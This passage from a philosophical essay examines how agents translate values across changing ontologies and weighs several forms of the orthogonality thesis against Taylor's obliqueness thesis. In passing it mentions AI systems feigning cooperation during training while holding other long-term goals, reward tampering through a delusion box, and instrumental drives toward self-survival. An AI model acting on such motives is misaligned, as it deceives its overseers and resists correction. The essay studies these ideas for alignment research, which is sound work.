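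Yudkowsky also discusses harder cases. Suppose people valued the "heat" of chili peppers and of fireplaces as a single thing, then learned that it was two. By default they should value both, though they might decide that they had only ever wanted one. Or suppose they believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and valued that fluid. They could look for the closest thing to caloric in modern physics, perhaps electricity, but he thinks it would be better to go back to the feeling that caloric theory was meant to explain and start again from there.

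It is less clear when an agent should discard a theory and go back to the feelings behind it. Yudkowsky gives the example of Alice, who believes in private property and then realises that her body is constantly exchanging atoms with the air. She could keep her theory and say she owns a changing collection of atoms, or discard it and start again from her feelings about fairness and reward. Her theory didn't depend on a factual mistake, so keeping it seems reasonable. But Yudkowsky lists several policies for deciding which theories to keep, and doesn't choose between them.

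His rule is persuasive when science has already discovered what something consists of, but it doesn't help anyone make that discovery. It also works only if the thing is real. One commenter on Dai's essay pointed out that something in your ontology that doesn't exist is much harder to deal with than something that merely isn't fundamental.

The temperature agent shows what the rule can and can't do. Quantum physics defines temperature in a way that closely matches the classical definition for the air in a room. But atoms keep some of their motion even at absolute zero. Near that point, an agent that wants a certain temperature and an agent that wants a certain amount of motion will want different things, a distinction de Blanc's agent never had to make.

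### The hope for a general procedure

Dai hoped that somebody would discover a general procedure for moving from any ontology to any other, which might solve many ethical problems at once. But he also thought there might not be one. The procedure would have to be principled enough to satisfy the many people who dislike moral arbitrariness, and evolution put human models of the world together so haphazardly that no principled translation may exist.

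A commenter thought, contrary to Dai, that we are more likely to end up with too many acceptable translations than with none. If we require only that the robot still collect change in the house it was built for, a great many translations will work, and each further requirement rules out some of them.

Another commenter argued that our values already apply to the real world. One process takes the world and produces a person's model of it, and another takes the model and produces her judgement of how good things are. Together, they give a judgement for every state of the world, whatever the world is made of. This is true, but the combined process includes her mistakes. If a film of contented dogs would fool her, the film gets the same score as real dogs. The process also gives no sensible answer for a world too strange for her to model.

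In a later exchange with Taylor, Dai said that the failure of existing methods was very weak evidence that the problem has no solution. Taylor replied that an ideal solution would need the new ontology to agree with the old one and only add detail, and that physics hasn't developed that way. Her reply is a good reason to think that no translation can preserve everything, but a translation might still preserve enough for the agent to accept it.

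### New possibilities in decision theory

Decision theorists have studied a milder version of the problem, called *awareness growth*, in which an agent begins to consider possibilities that hadn't occurred to it. Bayesian updating doesn't cover this case.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the agent should keep the ratios between its old probabilities. If A and B are two of the possibilities it already considered, P is its old probability function and P⁺ is its new one, then:

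P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Suppose your credence is 0.4 that tomorrow will be rainy and cold and 0.1 that it will be snowy and cold, and then you realise it might be misty instead. If you give mist a credence of 0.2, the other two should shrink to 0.32 and 0.08, so that the first is still four times the second.

Karni and Vierø derive this rule from assumptions about preferences, including that the agent's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which acts it is considering. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2012), which presents an earlier version, motivated a similar assumption by the idea that people's preferences about satisfying their basic needs never change, so someone who discovers a new food has found a new way to satisfy an old need. In a later paper, they quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who complained in 1966 that standard theory can't use a shopper's known preferences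 to predict her preferences once a new product appears. Karni and Vierø's theory can do this, but only because they assume that her old values survive. They then derive what follows for her beliefs.

The rule for beliefs has counterexamples. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* describes someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests they may be planning a surprise party for him, which hadn't occurred to him. This new possibility rightly makes an affair seem less likely relative to an ordinary friendship.

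The rule can fail even when the new ontology only refines the old one. In another of their examples, you think the local cinema is equally likely to be showing a thriller or a comedy. You then realise that the language of a foreign film can be easy or difficult. The owner is simple-minded, so you expect an easy film, and you associate easy films with thrillers. If your credence in an easy film is 0.8, and the chance of a thriller is 0.7 for an easy film and 0.3 for a difficult one, your credence in a thriller should rise from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

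A defender of the rule could say that the agent first becomes aware of the new distinction, which leaves the old ratios unchanged, and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing happens between the two steps that would explain the learning. They conclude that a new concept can change how an agent understands all its old propositions, so there is no general way to separate the beliefs the concept affects from those it doesn't.

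Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, uses a pair of cases to make a different objection:

- You are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear somebody singing in the shower. You give a credence of 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob, the only tenant you know of. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.
- Somebody is about to toss a fair coin. You give a credence of 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that on some coins it shows Stonehenge.

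In the flat example, you should move some credence from both the landlord and Bob to the other tenant. In the coin example, heads should stay at 0.5, and all the credence for Stonehenge should come from the lion. The two cases have the same logical form, so a rule based only on which possibilities include or exclude others can't give the right answer in both. Mahtani suggests that the answer depends on the attitudes you were already disposed to have towards possibilities you hadn't thought of.

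De Blanc's method uses more structure than this, including the probabilities of moving between states, so it might distinguish the flat from the coin. But a similar objection applies. Two agents in the four-place corridor could both want to stand in the third place, one because it is two steps from the left end and the other because it is one step from the right end. Their models and utility functions are identical, so his method has to give them the same translation, but they need different ones. Choosing the right translation for each agent requires information about its reasons or dispositions.

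*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) responds to Mahtani by dividing awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises its set of possibilities, and only then extends its beliefs to cover them. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends the more optimistic view that awareness growth is always refinement, in which the agent gets better at telling possibilities apart. This may be right about coming to consider new propositions, but someone who stops explaining heat by caloric and starts explaining it by the motion of particles also has to abandon an old way of dividing up the world.

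### Preferences about new options

Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015) deals more directly with values. Its theory is meant for agents that aren't aware of every possibility and don't have an opinion about everything. Bradley thinks that when such an agent conceives of a new option, it should keep its existing preferences and the ratios between its credences. A diner who prefers fish to lamb and then discovers dumplings should still prefer fish to lamb, but she can rank dumplings anywhere. She can also leave them unranked for now, since Bradley doesn't require agents to have complete preferences.

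This advice is sensible in the dumplings case, but less convincing when the agent learns a new distinction within its old options. Bradley holds that discovering that your categories were too coarse gives you no reason to change your attitude to those categories. But suppose the cinemagoer gave a German film a utility of 6 and a French one 5. She then realises that she would give an easy film 8 and a difficult one 2, whatever the language. If 40% of German films and 70% of French ones are easy, the expected utility of a German film is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 and that of a French film is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2, which reverses her original ranking.

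To keep her original preference, the cinemagoer would have to adjust her new utilities until they averaged 6 and 5 again. But she chose 6 and 5 before she had thought about difficulty, so it seems more reasonable to change her mind. An agent that refines its ontology can always keep its old values exactly, but the refinement may give it a good reason to change them.

### Faith, persons and quantum mechanics

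Dai thinks that loss of faith, often given as an example of an ontological crisis in humans, is at most a mild one. A believer's model of the world contains gods, herself, other people and matter. Losing her faith removes only the gods, which is a tiny change compared with a move to particle physics.

But a small change in ontology can have a large effect on values. One commenter on Dai's essay considered a believer who ranks options first by whether they displease God and uses her other preferences only to break ties. Like the ferry captain who put safety first, she will hardly ever act on her lower priorities. If she stops believing in God, those other preferences will determine all of her behaviour.

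A believer might also have thought that "good" simply means "what God wants". Yudkowsky says that if she lost her faith, she could despair, look for the closest thing to a God and obey that, or return to the feelings about right and wrong that she had before she adopted the theory. He thinks most people would find the last option most attractive. That option is available only if she had such feelings independently of her religion.

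Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) proposed a change to more of the everyday model. It argued that being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character. Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of his brain into two bodies, each of which wakes up with his memories and character. He can't be identical to both, since they are two people, and there is no good reason to pick one, so he seems to be neither. Yet this doesn't seem as bad as death. Parfit concluded that the connections are what matters, and that they come in degrees and can hold between one person now and several people later.

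Someone who wants to survive is therefore in the same position as the agent that wanted to stand in the third place. Until now, being the same person and being connected in the right way have always coincided. Parfit found his conclusion liberating and wrote that he cared less about his own death and more about other people, so his values seem to have changed along with his ontology. Some people accept his arguments but still fear death as much as before, perhaps because they use the old model whenever they aren't doing philosophy.

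By contrast, physics students don't usually change their taste in art or lose interest in sex after a course on quantum mechanics, although few changes in ontology are larger. This shows that the size of a change in ontology is a poor guide to its effect on values. Some people go further and take it as evidence that new ontologies don't change values.

The students' values survive partly because they don't depend on anything that quantum mechanics rejects. A student who likes a painting has no view about whether its atoms have definite positions, while the believer's idea of goodness depended on the one thing she stopped believing in. The students also still face much the same choices, because the old and new theories make nearly identical predictions about paintings and people. Any reasonable translation of their values would therefore lead them to act in the same way.

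New knowledge could force agents to clarify their values if they used it to do things that nobody could do before. Physicists have known for a century that a year on Earth can differ from a year by a traveller's own watch. People who value happy years haven't had to decide which kind of year to count, because nobody has travelled fast enough for the difference to matter. An agent that could build a fast enough spaceship would have to decide which to count.

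## Whether intelligence and values are independent

An agent that has to choose between two kinds of year faces that choice only because it became more capable, and choosing makes its value more specific. Taylor concludes from cases like this that values are not independent of intelligence. Whether she is right depends on what "independent" means, and people have used "orthogonality thesis" for at least three different claims.

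### Three claims with one name

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating digits of pi forever.

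Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complex motivations. And an agent may not count as having a motivation unless the motivation affects its decisions, which also takes processing power. He added that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and doesn't imply that people could easily give a superintelligent agent a goal of their choosing.

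In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal itself. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to work out the same thing, so it could be at least as good at making them as we would be.

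The thesis doesn't imply that any agent can achieve impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. It also allows for designs that can't have certain goals. For example, AIXItl can only have goals that are functions of its percepts.

*a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the claim about possibility and then relying on a bolder one, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. This bolder claim, which we can call the statistical form, is about how often combinations of the two occur.

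| Form | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Almost any goal can go with high intelligence | A large class of goals that no intelligent agent could have |
| Strong | Having the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it | A goal that agents could pursue well for pay but not for its own sake |
| Statistical | Among agents that actually arise, intelligence tells us little about goals | A correlation between the two |

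If we read Bostrom's wording as covering every level of intelligence, the animal that can't count is a counterexample. The online discussion *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* includes the claim that such cases kill the thesis "stone-dead", because some goals don't fit into a simple world model. But this limit applies only to simple minds. *As to “no reason to get complicated”, how would you know?* points out that a person can easily work out what a cow is trying to do, and could pursue the same things if her mind had been built to want only those. One commenter therefore proposed replacing the thesis with an "upscalability" thesis: if an agent with a certain goal is possible, so is a much more intelligent agent with the same goal.

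### Armstrong's defence

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrow version of the orthogonality thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of feasible complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Armstrong concedes that the unrestricted thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. An agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function at all.

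He argues that anyone who denies this must accept some very strong claims. If no intelligent agent could have a certain goal, then a rich society that desperately wanted to build an agent with that goal would have to fail, even with a million years to try. Evolution and every possible course of training would also have to fail to produce one.

Armstrong also describes a way to build such an agent. An *oracle* is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. We could connect it to an AI of human ability with any goal we like, and let this AI ask the oracle which of its options would best achieve the goal. The two together would be a superintelligent agent with that goal.

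This argument is persuasive for any goal that a human-level mind can put into words, including sand-counting and paperclips. But it assumes that the oracle and the questioner mean the same thing by "diamond" or "year", so it does not address the problem of translation. Armstrong's appeal to AIXI has a similar gap. He argues that we can pair any measurable goal with a reward, and that AIXI will maximise any reward. But an agent with a delusion box can maximise its reward while ignoring the goal its designer intended.

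### Convergence and obliqueness

The opposite view is that intelligence pushes all agents towards the same final goals. Taylor calls this the *diagonality thesis*. Some of its supporters expect agents to converge on morality. The philosopher Alan Gewirth, for instance, argued that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. The philosopher Nick Land expects agents to converge on intelligence itself, so that they want above all to think better.

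Bostrom's separate idea of *instrumental convergence* holds that agents with many different final goals will want some of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. An agent that counts grains of sand and one that makes paperclips could both want a power station without sharing any other goal.

Armstrong argues against convergence by repeating an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He also points out that people who wanted to build an AI with a particular goal, and who suspected that its goals would drift, would do everything they could to prevent the drift, and convergence requires all of them to fail. He accepts that this argument is weaker against the more modest view that some large categories of goals are impossible for any superintelligence people could design.

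Taylor rejects convergence too, because ideal theories of rationality don't determine an agent's utility function or its prior credences about questions that no evidence could settle. But she also rejects strong orthogonality, and she thinks even the weak form is in doubt. Her obliqueness thesis lies between convergence and orthogonality. She guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, which would be almost complete convergence, though she admits it is unclear what the angle measures. A commenter guessed 60 degrees, and nobody in the discussion suggested a way to test either guess.

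Apart from belief/value duality and logical induction, much of Taylor's case rests on four premises:

1. Weak agents are far from being ideal Bayesians with coherent utilities, and highly intelligent agents are close to it, so some values fit only some levels of intelligence.
2. Intelligence changes an agent's ontology, and a utility function is stated in an ontology.
3. Values that reuse structures the mind already has are shorter to specify, so they are likelier.
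4. Thinking reveals symmetries among the things an agent values, and its values change to respect them.

### Coherence and intelligence

Ideal rationality in a complex world takes more computation than a weak agent has. An agent that becomes more intelligent has a reason to drop preferences that others can exploit, like those of a traveller who pays to go round in a circle. Taylor infers that coherent values are awkward to combine with low intelligence, and incoherent values with high intelligence.

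A simple agent can have consistent preferences, and a capable one can have preferences that violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Their theorem doesn't require an agent to calculate anything, and an agent that distinguishes only two outcomes can't rank them in a circle. A clever traveller with circular preferences could foresee that a series of trades would leave her poorer and refuse the first one, keeping both her preferences and her money. A ferry captain who puts safety absolutely first breaks the continuity axiom but loses nothing by her own standards.

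Language models offer a rough test of whether coherence rises with capability. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". A program picked the most informative of the 124,750 possible pairs, and the models had to reply "A" or "B" to indicate which outcome they preferred. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

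They then gave each outcome a utility in the form of a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². According to this formula, a model chooses x over y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For example, if the parrot has a mean of 1, property rights for AIs have a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. The better the formula fits a model's actual choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

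The fit was better for larger models, which also gave firmer answers. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge were less likely to have circular preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes. The chance was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that answered at random.

These results fit Taylor's premise, but part of the trend could have other explanations. A small model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time once the researchers swap the order, so it will look indifferent when it has failed to handle the question. Random variation in a model's answers also produces circles. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes consistently but picks the higher one only 70% of the time. If we sample one answer for each pair, the answers will form a circle 21% of the time. So larger models could produce fewer circles because their answers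 are less noisy, even if the smaller models' rankings are equally consistent.

The format also leaves out a third answer, that the two outcomes can't be compared. A model that couldn't compare them, like the woman with two job offers, would still have to choose one. Firm answers to forced questions are therefore weak evidence that a model can compare any two outcomes. And the experiment recorded what models stated, which may differ from what they would do as agents.

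*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) builds on the same method to study models' preferences about education. It cites the trend with scale as an established finding but doesn't test it independently. A better test would vary the format, allow "no preference" as an answer, and include models released after early 2025.

Even if the trend is entirely real, coherence limits the form of preferences and not their content. There are 2^124,750 ways to choose between every pair of 500 outcomes, and only about 2^3,767 of them contain no cycles. Coherence therefore excludes nearly every pattern of choices, but each outcome ranks first in exactly one in 500 of the patterns that remain, so coherence doesn't favour any outcome over another. Mazeika and colleagues also changed one model's utilities to match those of a citizen assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations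 it hadn't met in training, which suggests that developers can alter the content of a model's preferences after they have become coherent.

A commenter on Taylor's post made the fair point, in her favour, that even if coherence doesn't restrict the content of values, something else could.

Taylor's first premise thus gives some support to a correlation between intelligence and values, which counts against the statistical form. It also counts against the weak form if "any goal" includes circular goals. It hardly affects Arbital's strong form, which concerns agents that seek high scores on some function of outcomes, because such agents already rank outcomes consistently.

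### Coarse goals in fine ontologies

If an agent states its values in terms of its ontology, and intelligence changes that ontology, then intelligence and values should be correlated. For example, Taylor thinks paperclips matter most to minds of roughly human intelligence and are a less natural goal for much more intelligent ones.

One reply is that a capable agent can keep a coarse goal inside a fine ontology. If the new ontology only refines the old one, the agent's values can carry over exactly, as they did for the animal that learned to recognise its young by smell. The agent has to store the rule that connects the two ontologies, but this takes little of the capacity of an agent that can do particle physics.

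When the new ontology replaces the old one, no exact rule exists for translating the agent's goal. A superintelligence that aliens paid to make paperclips would have to decide whether a speck of bent wire counts as one, just like a superintelligence that wanted paperclips for their own sake. The paid agent could ask the aliens or notice what they paid for, but the other agent has nobody to ask. It could settle the question arbitrarily without being any less intelligent, but it might no longer be pursuing its original goal.

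Arbital accepts that difficulties of this kind could matter. If agents had special trouble making sure they kept pursuing any goal other than being nice, that would contradict the thesis. Some goals are harder to preserve than others, but nice goals don't have this advantage. A goal about percepts keeps its meaning through any change of ontology, as does the goal of calculating digits of pi. A wish for people to have happy years doesn't, so kind goals may well be among the hardest to preserve.

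An agent normally has a reason to protect its goals. In Arbital's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees that more people would die. This reason doesn't help in an ontological crisis, because the agent doesn't know which change would preserve its goal. For example, an agent that has just learned about relativity doesn't know which translation of "year" would keep its goal the same.

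I think this is the most convincing of the four arguments, but it doesn't refute the weak form of the thesis. Armstrong treats the thesis as a claim about which agents could exist, and explicitly excludes how agents change. A builder who already had the final ontology could state a goal directly in it. The argument counts against the strong form only if "no extra difficulty" also applies to keeping a goal while becoming more intelligent.

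### Values that reuse the mind's own parts

Taylor reads the strong form as a claim about the length of the program that specifies an agent:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant

She objects that an agent's goal and its intelligence can share parts. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to define an elegant proof from scratch, but only 200 bits in a mind that already has a theory of proofs. The whole agent is then 9,800 bits shorter than the formula implies and, if a program's probability halves with each extra bit, 2^9,800 times more likely.

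The premise is right, but sharing parts can only make an agent shorter. A builder can still write out the goal in full if the intelligent part of the agent accepts any goal, so the right-hand side of the formula remains an upper limit on the agent's length. Yudkowsky's wording requires only that no goal adds *extra* difficulty, so it allows some goals to reduce the difficulty. Taylor's argument therefore refutes the equation, but not the strong form as Yudkowsky stated it.

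A difference in length is more relevant to the statistical form, though nobody builds agents by picking programs at random. According to Redwood Research's *the behavioral selection model*, we should expect AIs to have motivations that make them behave in ways that get those motivations selected by training. An AI that wants reward can behave just as well in training as one that has a different long-term goal and cooperates for now. Where training doesn't distinguish between motivations, a difference in length might decide which one the AI ends up with.

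This wouldn't necessarily favour lofty values, because a model that has learned from human text already has concepts of both elegance and paperclips, and either would be easy to reuse.

### Symmetries

Taylor lists several surprising claims about value that people seem to accept more often the longer they think about the subject. One is that personal identity can't depend on having the same atoms, because that would mean distinguishing between identical arrangements of matter. Another is that most people are much too cautious about bets.

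The claim about bets is the easiest to make precise. Suppose a woman would turn down a coin toss in which she would lose £100 or win £110, at any level of wealth. If she maximises expected utility, and each extra pound is worth no more to her than the last, then the value of an extra pound to her must fall by at least an eleventh each time she gets £210 richer. Even an unlimited gain would then raise her utility by at most 2,310 times as much as one extra pound would now, while losing £2,000 would lower it by more than 3,000 times as much. She must therefore also refuse a coin toss in which she would lose £2,000 or win £1 billion. The economist Matthew Rabin published a well-known result of this kind in 2000.

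Most people who learned this would want to change something. They could start accepting the small bet, refuse the large one, or give up expected utility. The argument shows that their preferences conflict, but not which to give up. This is an example of what Taylor means by an oblique change, because thinking changes what people want without leading them all to the same preferences.

Her evidence that such changes follow from intelligence is weak. People who find these arguments attractive are more likely to keep thinking about them, and many probably learned them from one another. An agent can also notice an asymmetry in its values without changing it. Bostrom uses Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom points out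 that the man could still be superb at prediction and planning.

Thinking about symmetries seems to change the values of agents, including people, whose preferences are partly unformed or in conflict. An agent with an exact and consistent goal has no such gaps or conflicts to resolve. So the premise gives us a reason to doubt the statistical form for minds like ours, but not the weak or strong forms.

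### Dai's exchange with Taylor

In the comments on Taylor's post, Wei Dai argued that even if values shift with intelligence, trying to give an AI good values is as important as ever, unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same values. He added that Yudkowsky had recognised similar complications early on. Yudkowsky's proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, was to aim an AI at what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, rather than at what they want now.

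Taylor disagreed with Dai about how important this is. She thought that people have less influence than Dai supposed, and that they can influence only a translation of their values. She also thought that Yudkowsky's proposal assumes extrapolating values across ontologies is easy. In her view, aligning a superintelligence with the values people already have is probably impossible. She recommended having preferences about modest increases in intelligence and not expecting those preferences to extend into the distant future.

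Dai replied that following this advice requires confidence that several philosophical positions are false, and he didn't know how to rule them out. He would rather keep options open, for example by pausing AI development or having a trustworthy group secure control of the future. Taylor answered that people who tried to take control of the future have a mostly bad record. Another commenter thought the record was good for people who tried to keep humanity in control without putting themselves in charge.

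Dai's first point is correct but incomplete. The obliqueness thesis denies convergence, so it implies that different starting points can lead to different outcomes, and people may care a great deal which one they get. Taylor's reply gives reason to think that people can choose the outcome less precisely. How much less depends on the angle between intelligence and values, which nobody knows how to measure.

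### Selection pressure

In 2026, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace published *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which moves closer to Land's position than Taylor does. Lumpenspace grants that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that strange minds are possible, but denies that we should expect a mind that reflects on itself and keeps improving to stay bound to a simple goal it picked up in training.

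The argument is that an agent that directly values intelligence and keeping its options open should eventually outcompete one that wants paperclips. The paperclip agent has to keep translating between physics and the everyday idea of a bent wire, and to resist changes that would make its motives more adaptive, while its rival has to do neither.

The argument depends on how much more slowly the paperclip maker grows than its rival. If the rival doubles in size every year and the paperclip maker grows 1% more slowly, the paperclip maker doubles 99 times in a century and the rival ends up only twice as large. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even an agent that began as a single atom would run out of material after about 266 doublings. By then, the rival would be about six times as large as the paperclip maker. A 1% slowdown might therefore never be decisive, though a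 20% slowdown would be. The essay doesn't estimate the size of the slowdown.

Valuing intelligence for its own sake may also be a competitive disadvantage. One commenter argued that because thinking uses energy, competition favours agents no more intelligent than they need to be. The winners might be simple probes that, like locusts, do little except spread and consume. Taylor replied that competition happens at many levels and that the winning groups would include very intelligent members.

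According to the essay, the strongest objection is that an agent with a simple goal might gain control of everything before competition could eliminate it. Lumpenspace replies that such an agent would still have to repair itself, watch for threats and manage its descendants, all of which require intelligence. This is true, but an agent can value intelligence as a means to these things and still have making paperclips as its final goal.

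The essay also argues that it is contradictory for an agent to be clever enough to win but never notice that its goal is an accident of training. A commenter answered that the agent would notice but not care. People know that their values came from evolution, which does not aim at their welfare, and they mostly keep those values.

Much of the dispute was about what the thesis claims. A critic argued that even the strong form concerns what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build in a universe without competitors, and readily acknowledged that competition makes some goals more likely to emerge than others. Lumpenspace insisted that the strong form means intelligence and goals are unrelated. In an informal poll quoted in the discussion, 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied at most an extremely weak relationship between the two. The critic was right by Arbital's definitions,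 but the poll suggests that Lumpenspace's misreading is common.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* therefore argues mainly against the statistical form. Lumpenspace lists observations that would count against this argument, such as capable models that keep their literal training goals through major changes of ontology, or agents that aim at intelligence and regularly lose to agents with narrow goals. Researchers could test both, at least in simple environments, but the essay reports no such experiments.
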